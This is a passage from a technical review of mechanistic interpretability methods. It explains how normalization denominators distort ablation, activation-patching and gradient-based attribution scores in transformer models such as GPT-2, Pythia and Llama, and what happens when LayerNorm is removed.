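Gong and colleagues did this to check conditional co-ablation, their method for finding backup heads. The method deletes each candidate head once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers. Each time, it measures the effect on the logits as the variance of their changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its original probability. A head's score is the effect of deleting it without the name movers minus the effect of deleting it with them, so a high score means the head became more important once they were gone.

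The 141 candidate heads included the eight known backups. The score ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94.1% of the time (an area under the ROC curve, or AUC, of 0.941). Ranking heads by the disturbance they cause in the intact model gave an AUC of only 0.603.

A shrinking denominator could distort such a score. If removing the name movers lowers the final denominator by 5%, every remaining head moves the logits about 5% more. Variance scales with the square of that effect, so each disturbance grows by 11%. A head that had been important all along would then look like a backup that became active only after the removal.

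To rule this out, Gong and colleagues recorded the denominator of every LayerNorm in the intact run of each prompt and reused those values in the ablated runs. Replaying the recorded values without an ablation reproduced the original logits to within 0.001.

| Measure | Live denominators | Frozen denominators |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for finding the backups | 0.941 | 0.983 |
| Mean growth of the eight backups | 0.076 | 0.062 |
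| Mean growth of the other heads | −0.001 | −0.030 |

Freezing the LayerNorm denominators cut the number of pairs in the wrong order from about 63 to 18, out of 1,064 possible pairs of one backup head and one other head. Also freezing the means that LayerNorm subtracts gave nearly the same AUC, 0.978.

With the denominators frozen, the backups kept 81% of their growth, so about a fifth of it depended on changes in the denominators. The other heads lost twice as much as the backups in absolute terms. With live denominators, rescaling had masked a drop in the average non-backup head's importance after the name movers were removed.

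Rescaling also cannot explain the changes in direct contribution described at the start of this section. Gong and colleagues calculated those contributions with each run's own denominator, so they do include some rescaling. But rescaling alone would triple the backups' contribution only if the denominator fell to a third of its value. The combined contribution of the heads that are neither name movers nor backups also changed sign, from −0.77 to +0.39, which multiplying by a positive factor cannot do. In a separate test, they removed the name movers while holding the backups' outputs at their intact values. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so the backups' response helps to preserve the answer.

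The response was also gradual. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in four equal steps, the backups' outputs grew to 1.04, 1.08, 1.11 and 1.15 times their original length, while the outputs of matched random heads stayed below 1.01 times theirs. If the backups switched on only when the name movers failed, their outputs would have jumped at some step.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later components already oppose a component in the intact model, and that ablating it reduces this opposition rather than activating a new response.

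Ahmad and colleagues asked versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B whether simple statements were true. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the attribute it asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53 to 57% of the logit difference between the right and wrong verdicts. The researchers call these neurons the core.

Instead of deleting the core, they set its activation to a point on a line:

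a(λ) = m − (λ/2) Δ

Here m is the neuron's average activation on the two paired statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the current statement. A dose of λ = 1 leaves the activation unchanged, λ = 0 removes the difference between true and false, and λ = −1 sets the activation to its value on the partner.

Any replacement value v also corresponds to a dose, λ = 2(m − v)/Δ, but in an ordinary ablation the experimenter doesn't choose it. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero on the true statement is a dose of −2, which goes past the value for the false one. Setting it to zero on the false statement is a dose of +2, which strengthens the signal the experimenter meant to remove.

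Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later unit supported the verdict at each dose. A unit here is a neuron or a single direction in a component's output. Its support, E, is the fall in the correct verdict's margin when its activation is replaced by the one it has on the partner statement, with the core dosed correspondingly in both runs. They found that E roughly follows a straight line:

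E(λ) = own + γλ

The slope γ measures how strongly the unit depends on the core, and "own" is the part that does not depend on the dose. A unit with a negative slope is a *counterweight*, whose support for the verdict rises as the core's signal weakens. A unit with a positive slope is a *relay*, which passes on the core's signal. Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

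The evidence supports a gradual response more strongly than an exactly linear one. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at ½ and −½ fairly well, explaining 65 to 91% of the variance depending on the model. But a quadratic curve through the same three points predicted them better, and the responses levelled off at doses beyond −1. In GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. This agrees with the gradual growth that Gong and colleagues saw in the same model.

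### The audit behind the 4.5% figure

A falling denominator could also make a unit's contribution grow with the dose, and an appendix to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* tests whether it explains the results. Let g be the final denominator in the intact run divided by the one in the dosed run. If nothing but this denominator changed, every contribution would simply be multiplied by g:

E(dosed) = g × E(intact)

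change in E = (g − 1) × E(intact)

This explanation fails most clearly where a contribution changes sign, because multiplying by a positive g can change only its size. One Gemma neuron lowered the margin on true statements by 1.42 in the intact model but raised it by 1.22 at the strongest dose.

Ahmad and colleagues measured g on 50 pairs of statements in each of three models, leaving out Mistral, and found values from 0.890 to 1.157. They then took one prominent counterweight per model and compared the observed change with the change that rescaling by g alone would cause, for true and false statements at two doses each. In six of the twelve comparisons, the predicted change was in the wrong direction.

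In the other six, rescaling accounted for at most 4.5% of the change. The maximum came from a Qwen neuron on true statements at λ = −7, far outside the natural range. The neuron's intact contribution was −2.86 and g was 0.890, so rescaling alone would produce a change of +0.315, whereas the observed change was +6.94. At λ = −1, which uses only values that the core naturally takes, the share never exceeded 0.6%.

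These percentages are small mainly because the neurons' contributions changed so much. The denominator did change. In Llama, the measured g of 1.157 enlarges every untouched write by 16%. Normalization could therefore explain much more than 4.5% of the change in a unit whose intact contribution was large and changed only slightly. The audit also covers only the final denominator, so the measured response includes any effect of earlier ones.

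The audit also does not carry over to deletion, as Ahmad and colleagues point out. Their intervention replaces a write with its counterpart from the partner statement, or at strong doses with an exaggerated version of that counterpart. The three-coordinate example shows why this matters. If the head writes 5 to the first coordinate on one prompt and −5 on its partner, the midpoint of the dose axis happens to be deletion.

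| Dose λ | Write | State | Length | Factor on the other coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | (7, 4, 4) | 9.0 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | (2, 4, 4) | 6.0 | 1.50 |
| −1 | −5 | (−3, 4, 4) | 6.4 | 1.41 |
| −2 | −10 | (−8, 4, 4) | 9.8 | 0.92 |

Deletion shortens the state, so normalization enlarges the other coordinates. A strong enough write in the opposite direction makes the state longer than it was originally, and normalization then shrinks the other coordinates. Ahmad and colleagues therefore place Rushing and Nanda's result in the range where normalization contributes, and they recommend freezing the denominator in any version of Rushing and Nanda's experiment that deletes the core.

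### Why 30%, 19% and 4.5% do not contradict each other

One more study helps to compare these numbers, because it reports each part of the repair in logits. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, used the same name task in GPT-2 XL and in six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They zeroed the heads that retrieve the right name and split the resulting repair into three parts:

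- **Release of suppression:** some heads lower the logit of the name that the model is about to predict, and they lower it less when the signal for that name weakens.
- **Backup response:** the net change in the contributions of all other surviving heads and MLPs.
- **Final normalization:** the part that appears only because the final denominator has changed.

In GPT-2 XL, deleting ten heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. Release accounted for 0.32 logits and the backup response for 0.51, which leaves about 0.14, or 14% of the repair, for normalization. In the Pythia models, the deleted heads had contributed about 0.8 logits. Normalization restored 0.009 to 0.120 logits, which is 1 to 15% of that contribution and 3 to 18% of the total repair.

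| Study | Intervention | Role of normalization that it counts | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | resampling single heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama | final denominator's effect on the correct token's logit | the head's direct effect | about 30%, after clipping |
| Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues | zeroing retrieval heads in Pythia | final denominator's effect on a logit difference | the heads' direct contribution | 1–15% |
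| Gong and colleagues | zeroing three heads in GPT-2 Small | all denominators' effect on the backups' scores | the growth of those scores | 19% |
| Ahmad and colleagues | swapping one or two neurons in Llama, Gemma and Qwen | final denominator's effect on one later neuron's contribution | the change in that contribution | at most 4.5% |

Rushing and Nanda's results and the Pythia results on the name task use nearly the same baseline but differ by a factor of two or more. The choice of score may explain much of this difference. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* defines its quantities so that the normalization term equals (1 − S′/S) times the logit difference after the ablation. For Pythia-410M, the term is 0.120 logits and the logit difference is about 4.4, so the denominator shrank by roughly 2.7%. If a single token had a logit of 10, of which one head supplied 1, the same shrinkage would restore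 about a quarter of that head's direct effect. The same change in the denominator can therefore appear as 15% or 25%, depending on whether the experimenter measures a logit difference or a single logit. Rushing and Nanda's clipping and their selection of tokens also affect their figure.

The Pythia and GPT-2 XL measurements are the most direct estimates of how much of the self-repair after an ordinary deletion is due to normalization, at least for the final denominator. In those measurements, the share was less than a fifth. The 19% and 4.5% figures can't be used to estimate this share. The 19% is the part of a squared disturbance that disappeared when Gong and colleagues froze all the denominators, including those inside the network. The 4.5% concerns single neurons chosen because they respond strongly, under an intervention that need not shorten the state.

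A further experiment on the Pythia models supports the view that normalization accounts for a modest share of the repair. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues fixed the outputs of the selected backup heads and the suppressing heads at their values from the intact model. The normalization denominators could still change, so repair caused mainly by normalization would have survived. In the 410-million-parameter model, repair fell from 0.86 logits to 0.07. In the 1-billion-parameter model it vanished, and the logit difference fell by slightly more than the deleted heads had contributed.

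Normalization does not always help, however. In GPT-2 XL, its contribution peaked at 0.21 logits and became slightly negative once more than about 140 heads were removed. The logit difference was still positive on average, so the final state must on the whole have become longer, presumably because of what the remaining components wrote. An experimenter therefore cannot correct for normalization by subtracting a fixed percentage from every ablation result.

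### What a frozen denominator controls for

The right control depends on the experimenter's question. Someone who plans to prune a head needs the result with live denominators, because the pruned model will compute its own. To find out whether other components changed their behaviour, the experimenter should compare the live run with one with frozen denominators.

Freezing only the final denominator removes the direct rescaling of the logits. Intermediate blocks still receive larger inputs after a deletion, and the measurement counts the resulting writes as responses by those blocks. Freezing every denominator also removes these larger inputs, but blocks may then receive vectors of a length that normalization would never produce. In the three-coordinate example, deleting the write of 5 while keeping the denominator at 9 gives the next block a vector of length 2/3 instead of 1. Some of the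 difference between a live run and a fully frozen one may therefore come from blocks reacting to unusual inputs.

Alternatively, Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zero ablation, since it tends to change the state's length the most. Resampling reduces the problem, but the denominator still shrank on about nine in ten of the tokens they examined. Researchers can also hold denominators fixed during backpropagation, or use models with LayerNorm removed. For an ordinary ablation, the simplest safeguard is to record S and S′. Multiplying the logit difference after the ablation by 1 − S′/S then gives the final normalization's contribution in logits, without a second run.

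## Patching activations and estimating the result with gradients

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a run on a second prompt, so, like resampling, it usually changes the normalization denominator less than deletion does. But the rest of the state comes from one of the two prompts, and the measured effect depends on which one.

Activation patching uses a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour under study, and a corrupted prompt that differs in a key detail. *Noising* runs the model on the clean prompt and inserts one activation from the corrupted run. *Denoising* runs it on the corrupted prompt and inserts one activation from the clean run. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), noising shows which activations are necessary for the behaviour, and denoising shows which are sufficient to restore it. In both cases the patching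 score is the change in an output such as a logit difference.

### What a patching score estimates

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, analyse these scores with causal mediation analysis, a statistical method for dividing an effect among the paths that carry it. Let Y(rest, component) be the output when the component's write comes from one prompt and everything it is added to comes from the same prompt or the other one. Later blocks respond freely in every run. Then

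natural indirect effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

pure indirect effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

Noising measures the natural indirect effect, and denoising measures the pure indirect effect. The interaction effect, which Vaidyanathan and colleagues write as INT, is the natural effect minus the pure effect. It measures how much the component's effect depends on the prompt that supplied the rest of the state.

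The four states in the opening example show how a denominator alone can produce such a difference. Let (2, 4, 4) be the clean state, (7, −4, 4) the corrupted one, and the second normalized coordinate the output. The component writes only the second coordinate.

| Rest of the state | Component | State | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | (2, 4, 4) | 2/3 |
| clean | corrupted | (2, −4, 4) | −2/3 |
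| corrupted | clean | (7, 4, 4) | 4/9 |
| corrupted | corrupted | (7, −4, 4) | −4/9 |

Noising gives a score of 12/9 and denoising gives 8/9, although both swap the same two writes. The noising score is 1.5 times as large because the denominator is 6 in the clean surroundings and 9 in the corrupted ones. The difference between the two scores, 4/9, is the interaction effect.

For a smooth network, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

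INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the difference between the component's clean and corrupted writes, and δ_B is the difference in everything those writes are added to. H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the state, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the four states. The size of INT is therefore at most ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × the largest curvature in that region.

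The interaction vanishes if either difference is zero, or if the effects of the two differences add throughout the region. They add when the function is affine, meaning a linear function plus a constant. Holding the denominator fixed would make the example affine and remove the interaction. A real network with its denominators held fixed would still have curvature from its attention and MLP blocks.

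The bound on the interaction shrinks in proportion to δ_M, but so does the component's own effect, so small components are not necessarily safer to patch. The size of the interaction relative to that effect depends on δ_B. For a single normalization layer, the curvature falls with the square of the state's length, so δ_M and δ_B should both be measured relative to that length. Suppose a component's write changes by 5% of the state's length and the rest of the state by 50%. The component can then move a normalized reading by about 0.05, and the interaction through the denominator can be as large as about 0.03. Patching a component half the size would halve both numbers, while choosing two prompts with more similar states would reduce only the interaction.

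### Interaction effects in GPT-2's name circuit

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured these effects on the name task from the previous section. Researchers call this task *indirect object identification* because the right answer, Mary, is the indirect object of the sentence. An earlier analysis of GPT-2 Small assigned 26 of its 144 attention heads to the circuit for this task. Early heads detect that John's name occurs twice. *S-inhibition heads* use this to steer the name movers' attention away from John, the subject. Two *negative name movers* lower the model's score for the right answer.

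Each of the 1,000 clean prompts had a corrupted partner with the same template but newly drawn names, none of them repeated. The output was the logit difference between the two names.

| Head | Role | Denoising score | Noising score | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | +2.58 | +0.29 | −2.28 |
| L9H6 | name mover | +1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.02 | +1.21 | +1.24 |
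| L5H5 | early (induction) | +0.02 | +1.08 | +1.06 |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.61 | −1.25 | +0.37 |

(L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero.)

The two scores would lead to very different accounts of the circuit. L9H9 ranks first among all heads by denoising and twelfth by noising, while L9H6 falls from second to 142nd. All nine early heads rank in the top 26 by noising, but only L5H5 does by denoising. An early head's signal about a repeated name is of little use in a corrupted run because the later heads that would act on it lack the rest of the clean information.

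The study doesn't separate out how much of this is due to normalization, because its proof treats each LayerNorm as part of the component that follows. For the name movers, though, a changed denominator is unlikely to be the main cause. If the intact logit difference is close to the 2.57 that Gong and colleagues measured, losing L9H6's 1.09 would leave about 1.5, and the final denominator would have to halve for the difference to end up 0.47 higher than it started. Replacing one head's output is very unlikely to do that, so most of the compensation must come from other components.

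The results also depend on the corrupted prompt. With symmetric token replacement, which replaces words with others of the same kind, the interactions nearly disappeared and the two rankings almost agreed. But noising then ranked none of the four induction heads in the top 26. Making the prompts more similar reduces the interactions partly by hiding components that matter. If the corrupted prompt also repeats a name, a head that detects repetition behaves similarly on both prompts, so patching it changes little.

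### Interactions between particular heads

INT describes a component's interaction with everything else at once. To find out which components interact, one has to patch them together. For two components or groups A and B,

joint effect = effect of A + effect of B + cross-interaction

where all effects are noising scores. A positive cross-interaction means that A matters more once B has been patched, as one would expect of a backup.

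Three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers have about the same effect whether or not the name movers work, since their cross-interactions with the name movers are at most 0.02. All four have a negative INT, so a negative INT does not show that a head takes over when the name movers fail. The cross-interactions of all eight known backups add up to 1.06 logits, of which two other heads supply 0.86. One of these, L11H2, lowers the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model and raises it by 0.24 once the name movers are patched. You could not have identified either head as an important backup from its individual score.

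Interactions between patches can be larger than the effects of individual patches. Patching all the heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 if the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 if the circuit has already been patched. On 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, patching every head in the model lowered the logit difference less than patching only the 26 heads of the circuit.

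In a second task, GPT-2 Small had to choose an end year later than a given start year. Ablating the layer 1 MLP lowered the score by 0.37, and ablating the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.52. Ablating both lowered it by 1.11, so testing them one at a time would have missed a fifth of their joint effect.

Testing every possible interaction is infeasible, because a circuit of 26 heads contains 325 pairs and about 67 million groups of two or more. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting interactions as a diagnostic instead of trying to eliminate them. A large INT indicates that a component's score depends on its surroundings, but not why. Running both noising and denoising is enough to obtain the INT of a single component.

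### The gradient shortcut

Even patching one component at a time can be too expensive. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and patching each of them would take a separate run. *Attribution patching*, which Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, introduced, estimates all the scores from two forward passes and one backward pass:

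estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient of the output at the clean activation

This extrapolates linearly from the clean activation to the corrupted one, using the gradient at the clean activation. The result estimates the noising score with the sign reversed, because it gives the new output minus the old. The estimate therefore also depends on the rest of the run, since a gradient taken in the clean run describes a component's effect in that run. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) takes the gradient in the corrupted run instead, which estimates the denoising score.

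Kramár and colleagues looked for important components that the gradient estimate misses in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. One cause of these misses was saturated attention. When a head already gives nearly all its attention to one token, a small change in its input barely changes the attention weights, so the gradient is close to zero even if the full patch would redirect the attention. Recomputing the attention weights before applying the gradient corrected most of these errors.

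Another cause was cancellation between a neuron's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later blocks, for a true effect of 0.1. If the gradient estimate overestimates the size of the indirect part by 10%, the estimated total is 0.01. Two of the worst misses that Kramár and colleagues corrected were for neurons whose direct effects were about 5 and 12 times their total effects. To correct such misses, they repeat the backward pass with the gradient through a different layer set to zero each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates.

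### When a frozen denominator gives a better estimate

Normalization causes a different error. The gradient through RMSNorm leaves out the part of a change that lies along the clean state and divides the rest by the clean state's RMS. This estimate can be badly wrong for a large patch, because moving far enough opposite to the clean state reverses its direction, and the gradient misses that change.

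Nanda proposed treating the denominator as a constant when computing the gradient. The gradient then keeps its component along the state but does not account for changes in the state's length. Kramár and colleagues compared the two estimates in a toy model consisting only of a normalization layer without a gain. Four patches to the state (2, 4, 4), whose second normalized coordinate is 0.67, show how the estimates differ.

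| Patched state | True change in the second coordinate | Ordinary gradient | Frozen denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −4, 2): same length, at right angles | −1.33 | −0.67 | −1.33 |
| (−2, −4, −4): same length, reversed | −1.33 | 0 | −1.33 |
| (2.5, 4, 4): close, slightly longer | −0.020 | −0.019 | 0 |
| (2.2, 4.4, 4.4): same direction, 10% longer | 0 | 0 | +0.067 |

In the right-angle case, both states have length 6, so the denominator does not change and freezing it introduces no error. The ordinary gradient recovers only half of the effect. Its estimate of the whole normalized state is (1, 0, 1), while the true result is (0.67, −0.67, 0.33).

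The state (2.5, 4, 4) is the opposite case. The patch raises only the first coordinate, but the second normalized coordinate falls because the denominator grows from 6 to 6.18. Freezing the denominator removes this effect, so the frozen estimate is off by 0.031 over all three coordinates, compared with 0.004 for the ordinary gradient.

For the general result, scale the clean state to length 1. Let x be the part of the patched state that lies along the clean state, y the length of the part at right angles to it, and ρ = √(x² + y²) the patched state's length. Measured as the distance from the true normalized state, the errors are

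ordinary gradient: √(2 + y² − 2(x + y²)/ρ)

frozen denominator: |ρ − 1|

The frozen estimate is exact whenever the two states have the same length. If the patch adds a vector at right angles to the clean state, x is 1 and both formulas give the same error, because the ordinary gradient drops only the part of the patch along the clean state, and here that part is zero. Kramár and colleagues find that freezing is also better whenever the angle between the two states exceeds 60 degrees, except in unusual cases where x is above 1. When the states are close together, freezing often makes the estimate worse.

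They therefore expected that freezing would generally not help for single neurons and heads, whose writes are small compared with the state, but would probably help when patching the whole residual stream at a token. They did not test this on real models. An experimenter who patches a whole state can check which case applies without another run, because the two forward passes already provide both states. For a patched component, adding the change in its write to the clean state gives the state that the next normalization layer would receive. But the formulas cover only that layer, and the patched signal usually passes through many more.

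### The fix in the backward pass

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) built this idea into a method called GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications) in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. GIM leaves the forward pass unchanged, so the model computes its usual denominators. In the backward pass, it divides each gradient by the stored denominator and leaves out the derivative of the denominator itself. Gong and colleagues instead froze the denominators in the forward pass.

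GIM makes two other changes to the backward pass. It flattens the attention weights by recomputing the softmax at a temperature of 2, so that one position does not cancel the gradient of another that carries the same information. It also halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input, since the ordinary gradient would count that input twice.

Edin and colleagues tested GIM on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which evaluates methods for finding circuits. They scored the connections between components, kept a given percentage with the highest scores, and replaced the values on the rest with values from another prompt. The benchmark measures the share of the full model's logit difference that the remaining circuit reproduces, averaged over circuit sizes. This average, the *circuit performance ratio*, can exceed 1 because removing connections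 that favour the wrong answer makes the logit difference larger than in the full model. A second measure, the *circuit-model distance*, is the average gap between the circuit's share and 1, so it also counts shares above 1 as errors.

| Method | Performance ratio (higher is better) | Distance from the full model (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Attribution patching | 0.93 | 0.08 |
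| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

Integrated gradients average the slope over several points between the two inputs, which takes more computation. GIM had a higher performance ratio than both versions of attribution patching in all eleven combinations of task and model, but it only equalled integrated gradients on distance from the full model. The distance measure uses the absolute values of the scores, so correctly identifying whether a connection helps or harms does not improve the result. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's advantage comes from getting the signs of the scores right, and they consider the distance measure flawed because it penalizes methods that find harmful connections.

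These results are for all three changes together. To separate their effects, Edin and colleagues used a task that takes less compute, scoring input tokens by their importance to a yes-or-no answer. They replaced the highest-scoring tokens and measured how far the output fell, with a larger fall indicating better scores. Removing the frozen denominator from GIM made this measure worse in 22 of 30 combinations of model and dataset. For Llama-3.2-1B on a question-answering dataset, the measure dropped from 0.69 to 0.36. In the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, however, the removal never made the measure worse and usually improved it.

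Adding only the frozen denominator to the ordinary gradient improved the measure in 16 of the 30 combinations and worsened it in 13. It helped on five of six datasets for Llama-3.2-1B but on only one of six for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Freezing the denominator alone therefore does not reliably improve the measure. There is no corresponding breakdown for the circuit benchmark.

GIM's results are compatible with the analysis by Kramár and colleagues because the two groups estimate different things. Kramár and colleagues want to predict the effect of one patch, which includes the effect of changing the denominator. Edin and colleagues treat the rescaling as self-repair and want scores that predict the effect of changing many components together. If an experimenter replaces most of a state with values from a similar prompt, the new state may have about the same length as the old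 one but a very different direction. Then frozen-denominator scores for the separate writes would add up to the right total, while ordinary gradients would give a total that is too small. This may help explain why freezing the denominator is useful on the circuit benchmark, but nobody has tested this explanation there by recording the states' lengths.

### How closely the estimates match real patching

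*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) also holds the denominator constant, so that the estimated effects add up to the output. Scaling the whole state does not change the normalized output, so multiplying each coordinate by its ordinary gradient gives effects that sum to zero. For the state (2, 4, 4) and a baseline of zero, the estimated effects of the three coordinates on the second normalized coordinate are −0.07, +0.37 and −0.30, which sum to zero although the output is 0.67. With the denominator held constant, the effects are 0, 0.67 and 0, which sum to the output. Jafari and colleagues call the loss of this total "relevance collapse".

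Their method, relevance patching, also treats attention weights and part of each activation function as constants, and halves the gradient at products. They compared it with real activation patching on 100 pairs of name-task prompts in eight models, patching the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the real effects was 0.006 for ordinary attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching. The gains were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. This fits the expectation that freezing the denominator helps with large patches, but as with GIM, the comparison changes several rules at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to the denominator.

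The ordinary shortcut does not always fail so badly. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares it with real patching in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. The correlation between the estimated and real effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 in π0.5. Excluding instruction changes involving directions raised the rank correlation in π0.5 from 0.097 to 0.251 but left the ordinary correlation almost unchanged. Because a good match in one model does not guarantee a good match in another, the only safe check is to actually patch a sample of components. Normalization is also not always what limits the shortcut's accuracy. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that attribution patching was no more accurate in a GPT-2 Small without LayerNorm than in one with it.

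## Testing models from which LayerNorm has been removed

Freezing the denominators removes rescaling from a single run, but the model's weights were still trained with denominators that varied with the input. A more direct test uses a model without LayerNorm. One write cannot rescale another in such a model, so any effect that remains must have a different cause, such as the attention or MLP blocks. An effect that disappears is harder to interpret, because it may have depended on the denominator or been destroyed by the extra training used to remove LayerNorm. The comparison therefore needs a control model that had the same extra training but kept its LayerNorm.

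### Replacing the denominator with a constant

GPT-2 Small has 25 LayerNorm layers, one before each of its 24 attention and MLP blocks and one before the output. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) replaced the denominator σ in all of them with constants, set to the average σ over ordinary tokens. Each LayerNorm layer then computes a linear function plus a constant, so it can be merged into the weights that follow.

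This is a bigger change than using frozen denominators, which keep a separate value for every token and so reproduce the original run exactly. Although σ varies little between most tokens, switching all the layers to constants at once broke GPT-2 beyond repair. Heimersheim therefore removed them gradually during fine-tuning:

1. Train briefly with every LayerNorm in place.
2. Replace σ before the MLP blocks, one block at a time, with some training after each replacement.
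3. Do the same for the attention blocks, first where they compute queries and keys, then where they compute values, which are more sensitive.
4. Replace σ in the final LayerNorm.
5. Remove the exceptions. The first token and end-of-text tokens have a much larger σ, so they keep a constant of their own until this point.

Removing LayerNorm took about 500 million tokens of fine-tuning and two hours on one GPU. The best model's loss on OpenWebText, the fine-tuning data, was 3.000, compared with 2.966 for a control with the same amount of fine-tuning. On the Pile, a broader collection of text, the gap was 0.05. Heimersheim estimates that this is like shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters.

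In July 2025, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* extended the method to GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters). The original procedure made gradients explode in the two largest models. To prevent this, the team updated the average σ throughout training until each replacement, and added a penalty that pushes all tokens towards the same σ before the output.

| Model | Steps | Loss of control | Loss without LayerNorm | Gap | Gap on filtered Pile |
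|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 300 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 | 0.065 |
| Medium | 500 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 | 0.063 |
| Large | 600 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 | 0.008 |
| XL | 800 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 | 0.017 |

The losses are for OpenWebText. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap.

The filtered results in the last column leave out a failure. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had a mean loss of 130 because of three sequences out of 10,000. All three contained characters that never occur in OpenWebText, and the loss on a single token reached 5 million. Without a final LayerNorm to limit the logits, a state vector with an unusually large norm can make them arbitrarily large.

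### The error in direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution keeps the final denominator fixed. To check its accuracy, the team subtracted one head's write from the final state, recomputed the final LayerNorm and recorded how far the correct token's logit fell. They call this fall the *direct effect*. (Rushing and Nanda use the same term for the value at the old denominator, which is what direct logit attribution reports.)

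The gap between the two values equals the self-repair that the final normalization produces when nothing else responds:

D − measured direct effect = (S/S′ − 1) × (L − D)

Here D is the head's term in direct logit attribution, L is the token's logit without fixed biases, and S and S′ are the final denominators before and after the subtraction.

The team compared the two values for every head in GPT-2 Small on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They divided the average size of the difference by the average size of the measured effect.

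| Version of GPT-2 Small | Error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 30–66% |
| Fine-tuned control | 58% | 39–75% |
| Without LayerNorm | 0% | 0% |

The zero only confirms that the removal worked, since S and S′ are now the same constant. The 49% is the informative result, and it is so large because the gap scales with nearly the whole logit, while most heads contribute little to the logit. Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30% may be lower partly because they kept only the tokens on which a head's contribution was largest.

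Using a single logit may also inflate the error, because L, and therefore the gap, includes any offset common to all logits. Such an offset doesn't affect the probabilities and would cancel in a logit difference.

Even without LayerNorm, direct logit attribution is exact only for the direct path from a head to the output, and it leaves out the head's effects through later blocks.

### Attribution patching without LayerNorm

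The team also expected removing LayerNorm to improve attribution patching, which uses a gradient to estimate the effect of a patch. They tested it on whole residual-stream states, for which normalization should cause the largest errors. They compared the estimates with the effects of real patching on 480 prompts from the name task, at every layer and token position in the original GPT-2 Small, the control and the model without LayerNorm.

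All three models gave very similar results. For each layer, the team summed the absolute errors over token positions and subtracted the LayerNorm-free model's total from the control's. The difference averaged −0.026 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so removing LayerNorm had no clear effect on the error. The team concluded that other nonlinearities, such as the attention softmax and the MLPs, limit the method's accuracy.

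Relevance patching combines a constant denominator with other changes to the gradient. If the denominator were the main source of error, removing it should have helped here, so the other changes are more likely to explain the method's large gains, at least in GPT-2. But the test covers one task in the smallest GPT-2, and the three models have different weights, so both the real patching effects and the estimates differ between them.

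### Neurons that work through the denominator

The removal test can also give a positive result. Some neurons in GPT-2's last MLP, called *confidence neurons*, write along directions that the output matrix maps to nearly zero. They barely change any logit directly, but they change the length of the state. The final LayerNorm then rescales all the logits together, which makes the model more or less confident without changing its ranking of the tokens.

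In GPT-2 Medium, the team identified the same top three confidence neurons in the original, the control and the LayerNorm-free model. Fixing each neuron's activation at its average raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the LayerNorm-free model. The effect was also much weaker in the control than in the original, so part of the change comes from fine-tuning rather than from removing LayerNorm's denominator.

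The models without LayerNorm are also overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The team doubts that the confidence neurons explain all of this. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) describes a mechanism that may account for some of the rest. A final normalization prevents the length of the last state from affecting the loss. When it is removed, a longer state lowers the loss whenever the correct token already has the highest logit, because the prediction becomes more confident, so training increases the length.

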